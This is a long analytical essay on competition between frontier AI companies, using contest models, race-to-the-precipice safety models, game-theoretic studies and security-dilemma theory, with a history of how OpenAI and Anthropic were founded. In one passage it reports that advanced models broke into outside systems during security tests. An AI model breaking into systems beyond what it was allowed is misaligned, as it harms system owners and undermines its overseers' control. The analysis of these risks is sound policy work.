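On a more sceptical reading, the executives talk about power because it brings in money. Anthropic, for instance, forecast in a 2023 pitch to investors that the best companies would soon be too far ahead to catch. Altman argued in a post accompanying the news of OpenAI's share filing that a handful of companies should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

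This is probably not the whole explanation, because Anthropic does not seem to have made its grandest claims where the most money was at stake. Its prospectus, which helped to raise more than $100 billion, does promise an "age of miracles". But Mowshowitz, who read it closely, found that it is mostly written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Part of the reason must be that investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. That risk also makes the claims that stayed in more credible than the same claims on a podcast. One of them is that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop.

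The sceptical reading explains most of what executives say on stage, but it is a poor explanation for Sutskever and Brockman's warning to the man who was funding them, or for Brockman's diary. It also leaves out the companies' employees, who hear these statements too. Anthropic warns in its filing that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. The employees also have a class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. An executive who began talking about the fate of humanity only to impress investors would by now have thousands of colleagues who believed him, and he could not run the company without them.

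## How an all-or-nothing prize changes what rivals spend and risk

How much a company in a race spends on winning, and how much danger it accepts, depends on how much worse it is to come second. The runner-up in an ordinary software market has little reason to risk everything to come first, but a company that expects second place to mean ruin or control by a rival can justify almost any expense.

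### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock described the standard model of such a contest in 1980. Each company decides how much to spend and doesn't get that money back, whether it wins or loses. Its chance of winning is its own spending divided by total spending, so a company that spends 30 against a rival's 10 has a three in four chance of winning.

Let winning be worth V and losing W. A company that spends x while its rival spends y expects to end up with

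W + (V − W) × x/(x + y) − x.

A competitor starts with W, spends x whether it wins or loses, and has an x/(x + y) chance of gaining the difference between winning and losing.

The company should raise its spending until the last dollar adds a dollar to its expected winnings. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by about y/(x + y)², so the company stops where (V − W) × y/(x + y)² = 1. Two identical companies spend the same amount, so y = x, the condition becomes (V − W)/4x = 1, and each spends (V − W)/4. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff after subtracting spending is (V + W)/2 − (V − W)/4 = (V + 3W)/4.

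The table shows the results when winning is worth 100. In the last column, a coin toss is assumed to pick the winner if neither company spends anything.

| Value of losing | Each spends | Each expects | Each expects if neither spends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| −100 | 50 | −50 | 0 |

When the runner-up earns 80, competition costs each company very little. When losing is worth −100, both companies expect a loss from racing, but neither can do better by quitting alone, because its rival would win and it would end up with −100. Both would be better off if neither spent anything, but then either could win by spending very little.

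Only the gap between V and W affects spending. If winning were worth 200 and losing were worth 0, each company would also spend 50, but it would expect to gain 50 instead of losing 50. Dread of a rival's victory therefore raises spending just as a larger prize would.

The same is true of the earlier thought experiment, in which first place was worth $100 billion and second place $20 billion. Two companies that care only about profit would spend $20 billion each. If the leaders of both also valued having control at $150 billion, they would each spend $57.5 billion and expect to come out $77.5 billion ahead. If they instead valued keeping the other from gaining control at $150 billion, they would each spend the same $57.5 billion but expect to lose $72.5 billion, so they would prefer that nobody build the system.

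More rivals make the contest more wasteful. With n identical companies, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the gap between the values of winning and losing. When winning is worth 100 and losing −100, two companies spend a total of 100 and five spend 160. Each of the five expects −92, barely better than the −100 it would get by quitting. Spending also rises when outspending a rival improves the odds of winning by more. If a company that outspent its rival two to one had four-to-one odds of winning, rather than two-to-one, two companies would spend 100 each and expect −100, the same as quitting.

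Unlike Tullock's contestants, AI companies recover some of their spending, because chips bought for the race can also serve customers. If they recover half, each company spends twice as much and expects the same net result. Revenue from customers can therefore increase spending on a race without making it less about winning.

### Racing to the Precipice

Tullock's contestants can lose money or the race, but the technology cannot hurt them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete by cutting safety instead. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum of µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

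A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the difference in value between winning and losing to a rival, which also sets spending in a Tullock contest.

The model is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, because it matters who wins only if the AI works. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so

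s = µ/(en),

or total safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose total safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

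| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

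Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when everyone knows who is ahead, because the team just behind could overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its safety level to its lead divided by e. When e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with a lead of 0.5 and 90% with a lead of 0.1. The rough tie that Tyler Cowen hopes for is therefore the most dangerous outcome in this version of the model. Cowen's argument was about the abuse of power rather than accidents, so a close race could protect people from a dictator and still make a disaster more likely.

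In this simplified model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what others do. Enmity also cannot exceed 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. Later models relax some of these assumptions.

### When a disaster would hit everyone

Companies might not slow down even if a disaster would ruin all of them, as the Tullock contest shows. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that, whoever wins, there is an even chance of a disaster that costs each company 80. The risk lowers the average value of winning to 60 and of losing to −40. The gap is still 100, so each company still spends 25, and would do so even if the disaster cost ten times as much. Each then expects to lose 15 overall, but would expect to lose 40 if it alone quit.

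*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives the same "cancellation effect" for the decision of when to deploy AGI. The harm from the disaster lowers the payoffs of both the leader and the follower, so it drops out of the comparison between them. As the harm grows, rational players deploy at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that firms may race for something they expect to be harmful. In the paper's model, this happens once there are more than a critical number of firms. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well try to win.

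The cancellation is complete only if a company cannot change the chance of disaster. If moving faster raises that chance, the company has some reason to slow down, but it bears only part of the harm. Gan (2026) estimated how much this matters for three companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. The race begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three.

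| Situation in Gan's model | Computing spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
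| One rule sets the same share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The table is useful mainly for showing how strongly the outcome depends on the prize, and its figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three companies would spend half their computing power on capability. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule to the contest, and the rest to each company's neglect of the harm it does to others. If the danger at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

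The winner among Gan's companies ends up with four times as much as each loser, but the losers still have valuable businesses. An ordinary commercial prize is therefore enough to produce a very dangerous race.

Gan also tested a requirement that every company spend 25% of its computing on safety. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%, but the companies put all their remaining computing into capability, which offset part of the benefit. Companies still have a reason to hurry if a safety requirement doesn't change the prize.

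### When rivals can respond

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* says most arguments for racing rely on this picture, and rejects it. Katzke and Futerman think a race between states to build superintelligence is instead a "trust dilemma", in which each state would prefer that both hold back and races only if it believes the other will.

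*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* summarises a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In the model, players face a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from losing control of AGI is smaller than the advantage of being first, but mutual restraint becomes stable if the harm is larger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) likewise concluded that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

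The apparent contradiction with the cancellation effect arises because the models make different assumptions about the rival. In Abraham and colleagues' model, players decide before the race starts, when one player's restraint can be part of a safe outcome. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the race is already under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate, so holding back would not prevent a disaster. The size of the disaster affects a player's choice only if holding back makes the disaster less likely, which usually requires the rival to hold back too.

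In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) showed how two companies could both stop developing more advanced AI without signing an agreement. In their model, each company advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. Developing more advanced AI is dangerous but selling existing AI is not, so once both companies have stopped, they can safely keep earning money.

If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither will go past the point where further progress would not be worth the danger even if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this, have nothing to gain from continuing, and stop too.

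The point at which companies stop can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, companies that always split the market evenly stop after running a total risk of disaster of about 22%. If market shares instead depend on progress, and a one-unit lead gives a company 2.7 times its rival's share, they may continue until that risk reaches about 78%.

The problem gets worse when companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The company that stops falls behind until its rival finds out, and if the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster is certain. Distrust also makes disaster more likely. When each company thinks it quite likely that the other will never stop, whatever happens, every stable outcome of the model ends in disaster. When trust is high, an endless race between two rational companies becomes very unlikely. At intermediate levels of trust, both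 outcomes are possible, and faster news can even do harm, because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh found that companies are mostly safer when they can see what their rivals are doing, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge made them less safe. The results differ because of what the companies know and whether they can act on it. Armstrong's teams make a single choice, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see a rival stop and do the same. A race might therefore become more dangerous when a company advertises how capable its models are, but safer when it lets rivals check that it has stopped.

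Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets companies resume after a pause. Racing is no longer stable once the hazard is high enough. Faster safety research and more patient companies favour pacing, but racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI capabilities can. Pacing also becomes harder if a company can hide a new AI model until its release, because the company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

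Economists disagree about how much a single company could achieve by slowing down. According to the University of Chicago's account, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down too if one firm convincingly commits to it. Gan is less hopeful. In his main case, rivals do not react to a small slowdown and only partly match a large one. All three firms would gain from a common rule, but each would want to speed up again if it could.

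### What people do in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played competing developers. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize but might then lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

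Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general attitude to risk, which they measured separately, did not predict how they played either. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, they found that a rival's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round.

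The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. The experiment also did not test how people behave when they dread losing or when a disaster would hurt everyone, because losers kept what they had earned and only winners could suffer a setback. The results do suggest that people respond more to a rival's last move than to the size of a risk, which fits the models in which rivals react to each other.

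*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI language models on the same game, in groups of two to five. The models' strategies differed, and larger groups did not play consistently more or less safely. Some models could state the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, so the models' choices are poor evidence of what companies would do.

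### Several winners, limited money and a comfortable leader

If several companies can win, the gap between winning and losing shrinks. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, but the winner has to give the loser 30. The gap falls from 100 to 40, so each company spends 10 instead of 25 and expects a net gain of 40 instead of 25. If they had to split the prize equally, neither would have any reason to spend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that players would stop deploying at an expected loss if the loser received a large enough share, or if a developer were liable for both players' combined losses. However, nobody could enforce that liability after a disaster that left no courts.

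Sharing money works less well if the loser dreads the winner's control. When losing is worth −100, a payment of 30 from winner to loser still leaves a gap of 140 between winning and losing. Each company spends 35 and expects −35, which is better than the −50 it would expect without the payment but still a loss. A large enough payment would close the gap in theory, but leaders who want above all to keep a rival from ruling them would probably not accept money in exchange for that risk.

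Limited funds can make both companies better off. If neither company in that contest could spend more than 10, each would still win half the time and would expect −10 instead of −50. But a company short of money can also cut spending on safety. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, a larger share of the industry's total goes to speed. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in the model. When there are few firms, extra resources also make AGI safer, because each firm can afford more safety as well as more speed, but when there are many, they make it more dangerous. The largest AI companies have less need to choose between speed and safety, since investors who believe the prize is huge will pay for a longer race.

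A leader with a large enough advantage might feel able to slow down. Under the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two states can either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the leader is far enough ahead, it may pause while the laggard races for its small chance of overtaking. When the two are nearly level, both tend to race, unless they think a catastrophe would be much worse than losing.

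In other contests, players who fall behind may give up. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests with many rounds. In a tug-of-war, where a player must get a certain distance ahead to win, falling behind discourages a player, and the players together always spend less than the prize is worth. Their total spending can come close to the prize's value if victory requires a long run of consecutive wins, because a single loss wipes out the leader's progress.

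A company that has fallen behind and become discouraged could still be dangerous, because it may take more risks even as it spends less. It would have to pay for extra computing itself and would probably not get the money back, while the harm from skipping a safety test would fall on everyone.

With leads as short as those of 2026, none of the leading American developers is likely to feel comfortable. A leader that expects the first superintelligence to decide everything would give up its best chance by waiting for the others.

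## Why distrust between AI companies can work like a security dilemma

A leading company would find it easier to wait if it could trust its rivals to wait too. In a security dilemma, even parties who want only to be safe lack that trust. Jervis thought the fear of holding back while others go ahead drives the dilemma most strongly. States can usually survive such a mistake. When a friend feared that war would ruin England, Adam Smith replied that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can survive a mistake can wait to see what others do, but one that could lose everything in a single defeat has to react to faint and ambiguous threats.

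People who believe a lead will be decisive cannot risk falling behind. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Its supporters said that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Similarly, an AI executive can tolerate a rival's lead only if they expect the market to have several winners.

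### Jervis's conditions applied to companies

Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If defence is cheaper, two equal states can both be safe, and an arms race between them dies down because each can answer the other's new weapons with fewer of its own. For companies, the closest equivalent of attack is trying to get so far ahead that no rival can stay independent, and that of defence is keeping close enough to prevent this.

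At present, defence is probably cheaper than offence, because followers can copy the leader. Recursive self-improvement could reverse this by letting the leader make more progress per dollar than anyone else, so that a company would be safe only if it led. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is most vicious when states can become secure only by expanding, because even those content with the status quo must then act like aggressors.

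The security dilemma also depends on whether defensive moves look different from aggressive ones. Forts can't be used to invade a neighbour, so a state that relies on them can protect itself without alarming anyone. Most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that even if the line is blurred, many cases fall clearly on one side or the other.

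With AI models, defensive and aggressive aims are very hard to tell apart. Suppose a company that cares about safety trains the world's most capable model. It may want to study dangers that appear only in such models, to have a say when governments write rules, and to pay its staff. Its rivals see that they are losing customers to a model that also helps build its own successor. They can't tell from the model which purpose came first. In 2023, Anthropic said it kept some of its research unpublished because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A year later, it released Claude 3 Opus, with higher test scores than OpenAI's GPT-4. A rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's aims had changed, even though Anthropic's staff could truthfully say they had not.

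Observers judge a state's intentions partly by looking for actions that a contented state would have no reason to take. According to Jervis, a new railway or port causes more alarm if it has no commercial value. This test seldom works on AI companies, because nearly everything they build has commercial value. Katzke and Futerman expect a state's superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make an agreement against such projects easier to verify. A company's project would be harder to distinguish, because the same data centres can serve customers and train the next model.

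Even protecting a model from theft is ambiguous. It looks as defensive as building a fort, but it also makes the leader's advantage last longer. Jervis gives a military example from 1936, when the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid. Forts that protected Germany would also make it easier for Germany to threaten those countries.

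Accidents can make a rival's intentions even harder to judge. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that advanced models had broken into outside systems during security tests. If one company's agents got into a rival's servers this way, the rival would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. It might also be unable to tell how capable the agents were. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides can easily disagree about which is stronger.

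Whether moving first gives an advantage is a separate question from whether attack takes fewer resources than defence. Before the First World War, European armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation and gain an advantage nobody could overcome, and each knew that the others believed this too. An AI company might move first by handing its research to an AI it hasn't finished checking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer loses to safety testing. Developers who regard the loss from coming second as infinite will rationally stop doing that testing.

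There are signs of such pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk. However, fear of losing sales might be enough to explain this change.

The comparison with 1914 is weaker here than it looks, because an AI company that moves first does not disable its rivals. It gains a lasting advantage only if its progress compounds. The navies of 1914 may be a better match than the armies. Mines, submarines and coastal forts made it foolish to attack a fleet in harbour, so each navy prepared to defend itself, and admirals were under much less pressure to strike first than generals.

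Jervis combined the balance between attack and defence with the question of whether anyone can tell them apart, which gives four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive and aggressive moves look alike | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety behave like aggressors | There is a dilemma, but states may still find policies that keep all of them safe |
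| Defensive and aggressive moves look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states get some warning | Doubly stable |

In the AI market of 2026, companies' moves are hard to interpret but catching up is still fairly easy, so companies could probably find policies that kept all of them safe. A belief in decisive advantage makes executives act as though they were already in the doubly dangerous situation, where catching up is also hard, or soon would be.

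They could be wrong, as Europe's generals were in 1914. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced observers that attackers would win the next war too, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis notes that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. Technology founders may have drawn a similar lesson from web search and social networks, where one company took most of the market.

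Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, gives these conditions less weight, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If so, the balance between attack and defence matters little, and the comparison depends mostly on whether companies, like great powers, lack a higher authority. Jervis's account suits companies better because it allows the dilemma to be mild in one period and severe in the next.

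### Promises that a winner could break

Fear alone does not explain why the parties fail to make a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon reasoned that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He thought rational states miss such settlements for two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which at least one side would later have an incentive to break the bargain.

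Suppose two equally strong companies compete for a market worth 100, spread evenly over ten years. Either could try to ruin the other through lawsuits, lobbying and poaching its staff. Each would have an even chance of taking the whole market, and the fight would cost each of them 10. Fighting is therefore worth 40 on average to each company. Sharing the market equally is worth 50, so they should share.

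Now suppose that one company will have superintelligence after a year and would then win any fight 95% of the time. It promises to keep sharing the market. But the remaining market will be worth 90 by then, so fighting would bring the weaker company an average of 4.5 at a cost of 10. The weaker company would accept nothing rather than fight, so the stronger one could stop sharing without starting a fight, and both know this in advance. The most the stronger company can reliably offer is all of the first year's 10. The weaker company does better to fight immediately and expect 40, although both would prefer to share if the promise were reliable.

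Whether the companies can reach a bargain depends on the size of the expected shift in power. If the stronger company's chance of winning rose only to 55%, its rival could expect 30.5 from fighting later. The stronger company would have to leave the rival at least that much, and by adding the first year's 10 it could offer a total of 40.5, just enough to prevent a fight. Small leads like those of 2026 therefore don't rule out a bargain, but the expectation of a decisive lead can.

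Fearon gives a real case from 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused to hand them over, partly because it distrusted Stalin and feared he would use them to press for more. The losses in the war that followed far outweighed the value of the islands, and Fearon thinks both sides had clearly wanted to avoid war.

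OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival has the same weakness, because anyone able to keep such a promise would also be able to break it. This is also true of Amodei's idea that democracies with powerful AI would share its benefits. Musk's co-founders seem to have understood this when they refused to rely on his word that his control of OpenAI would be temporary.

In Fearon's version of the problem, everyone fully understands everyone else's motives, and the weaker side knows that the stronger one will profit from breaking its word. This may be too harsh a view of AI companies, because some of their leaders may sincerely want to share. A leader who cared more about sharing than about what he could keep would have no commitment problem, but he would have great difficulty proving that he cared, and he couldn't commit his successor to sharing. Jervis makes the same point about statesmen,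 who cannot bind their successors or even their own future selves.

One remedy is for the leader to give away some sources of its new power. Fearon observes that a rising state may avoid an attack this way, as European states did when they let their neighbours make compensating gains. For an AI company, giving rivals shares in its profits would be a poor substitute, because the shares are worth something only while a court can enforce them. Giving rivals a copy of the model would work better, because they could use it even if the leader changed its mind. But that would put a dangerous system in more hands, and a company that distrusts its rivals' safety practices would be very reluctant to share it.

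### When there may be no next round

Ordinary competitors keep many promises that nobody enforces, because they expect to need each other again. Jervis explains that parties can build trust by breaking one large transaction into many small ones, so that each party can check whether the other has cooperated and loses little if the other has not. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that AI companies work together on safety research, and they could apply Jervis's method by sharing that research a little at a time.

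Suppose two companies warn each other about flaws in their models, which is worth 2 a year to each. Either could gain 10 by keeping quiet once, but the warnings would then stop for good. If *p* is the chance each year that the relationship lasts another year, the warnings still to come are worth

2 × *p*/(1 − *p*).

This follows from adding up the 2 that warnings are worth in each future year, weighted by the chance of getting that far. When *p* is 95%, future warnings are worth 38, so betrayal is foolish. When *p* is 50%, they are worth only 2. Betrayal is the better choice whenever *p* is below about 83%. If companies thought there was a one-in-five chance each year of somebody winning outright, *p* would be 80%, and they could stop cooperating even if they had cooperated happily for a decade.

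The problem is worse if a betrayal can leave the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to. Even the prospect of living side by side for forty years doesn't solve this, because the usual way to enforce cooperation is to punish whoever cheats, and the victim would be dead. A company with a decisive advantage would likewise have no reason to fear retaliation from its former rivals.

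Fearon also shows when the temptation to strike first is too strong for any peaceful division to hold. Suppose a state wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 30% if the other side does, and each side loses the equivalent of 15% of the stake by fighting. A state that attacks first can then expect a net 55% of the stake, so each side needs at least that much to leave the other alone. Together they need 110%, which no division can provide. But Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. He found no leaders who reasoned this way, even in July 1914. He thinks it more likely that the advantage of striking first leaves fewer acceptable deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

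The AI companies still seem to expect competition to continue, since Anthropic is willing to depend on Google, its competitor, for computing power. A sudden end to such arrangements would be a warning sign that this expectation had changed.

### Fear or ambition

A security dilemma in the strict sense requires that everyone would accept safety if they could get it. If one party wants to dominate, the others are right to be afraid, and better communication will not help much. Glaser, in *Interpreting the Actions of Giants*, divides states into those that want only to protect what they have and "greedy" ones that want to change the existing order in their favour. A state usually can't be sure which kind it faces, but it can learn something by cooperating. A security-seeking state is more likely than a greedy one to cooperate in return, which shows that it isn't driven by greed.

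Glaser's two types resemble leaders who want to deny control to a rival and leaders who want control for themselves, but neither quite fits founders who each think only they can be trusted. Suppose each of three founders would be horrified if one of the others controlled a superintelligence, and would feel safe only if he controlled it himself. None wants to rule for personal gain, but whatever makes one safe makes the other two unsafe. Good intentions don't solve this, because each founder may doubt the others' judgement as much as their honesty. Jervis considered the problem almost insoluble when statesmen believe their own security requires others to be insecure.

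Founders who act from fear differ from greedy ones only in that they would agree to nobody having the system. They would stop if every company could verify that all the others had stopped. A founder who wanted to use superintelligence for his own plans, however kind, would look for a reason to continue.

There is some evidence of fear among AI companies. In July 2026, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing no matter what seems "absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, Axios reported. Companies seeking security would say such things, but a call for everyone to slow down commits the speaker to little until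 somebody accepts it, and a company in front might want a slowdown that preserves its lead.

Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, according to VandeHei. Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their work secret, then helped to start the American bomb project because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, and later tried to restrain the bomb's use. He was motivated almost entirely by security. But the project continued after there was good evidence, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because of that evidence, while almost all his colleagues stayed. A company founded out of fear can also acquire other reasons to continue, including customers, investors and thousands of employees.

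Leaders can mistake a frightened rival for an aggressive one, and they can also make the opposite mistake. Jervis describes a 1949 Senate hearing at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. He could not imagine that an innocent country might fear the alliance. An AI company that thinks only reckless people could object to its growth makes the same mistake. Britain made the opposite one in the 1930s, when it treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances and tried to reassure him.

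### A chain of foundings

The companies' own history might be an example of the dilemma. *Defection logic in the AI arms race*, an essay by an unidentified writer, argues that people founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google, and that others founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Each group explained its decision in terms of safety, and each added a well-funded competitor to the race.

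Such a chain is not unusual in technology. In 1957, eight employees who could not stand working for William Shockley left his semiconductor laboratory and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, and other Fairchild employees founded AMD the following year. Nobody founded these companies out of fear that Shockley might take over the world. The AI foundings count as a spiral of fear only if they meet two conditions that the chip companies did not. The founders must have acted because they feared what a rival would do with its power, and the rival must have sped up because the new company made it feel less safe.

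OpenAI fits the first requirement well, since its founders' emails are full of alarm about DeepMind. The founders also began with a nonprofit, whose donors could not expect a return, and people who saw only a business opportunity would have been unlikely to do that. There is much less evidence that DeepMind responded out of fear. Even if it made counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, as was rumoured, that would be weak evidence of fear, because big companies do the same when most promising start-ups recruit.

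Anthropic is a more mixed case. Its founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, which *Artificially incautious* attributes to unease about OpenAI's approach to safety. But Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. That is a more ordinary explanation, and the eight who left Shockley might have given it too. Still, researchers worried about safety could have gone to a university or a government agency. By founding another company to train large models, they showed that they thought it mattered who was at the frontier.

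The events around ChatGPT's release are the best evidence for a spiral. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That autumn, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. According to a 2023 report in *The Atlantic*, OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch one of their own within weeks, and the result was ChatGPT. Although Anthropic had cautiously held its model back, the model seems to have hastened the product that set off the present race. Google soon responded by merging its two AI laboratories. But both companies could have acted this way without fearing domination, since OpenAI may simply have wanted to be first with an exciting product and Google had a search business to protect.

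Musk's motives are the hardest to judge. In March 2023, the month he set up xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A security-seeker who wanted everyone to stop but expected that nobody would might have done this, but so might a latecomer who wanted his rivals to stand still while he caught up. His earlier attempts to gain control of OpenAI make fear alone a less convincing explanation for him than for the other founders.

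Fear of a rival's power therefore helped to start at least one of these companies and probably two. Ordinary business rivalry would mostly explain how fast they have competed since. The outcome would still disappoint the founders who acted on that fear. Musk helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind, the one laboratory he then considered dangerous. He now distrusts several, and each spends more than DeepMind did in 2015.

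### No armies, shared owners and survivable defeats

The comparison with states is limited because companies cannot conquer one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk that one state will attack a rival before the rival can develop superintelligence. A company that expects to lose cannot attack its rival. It can spend more, sue, lobby or hire away staff, but none of these is likely to stop the rival within a week. A sudden crisis is therefore much less likely between companies than between nuclear powers, and companies have more time to discover that they were wrong about each other.

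Fearon points out that states sometimes fight because they fear the peace they would have to accept once a rival had grown stronger, even if they don't expect to be conquered. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the American government worried about the bargaining power of a country that controlled so much oil, not about an invasion of the United States. An AI company might similarly fear that it would stay legally independent but have to accept whatever terms the owner of a superintelligence offered.

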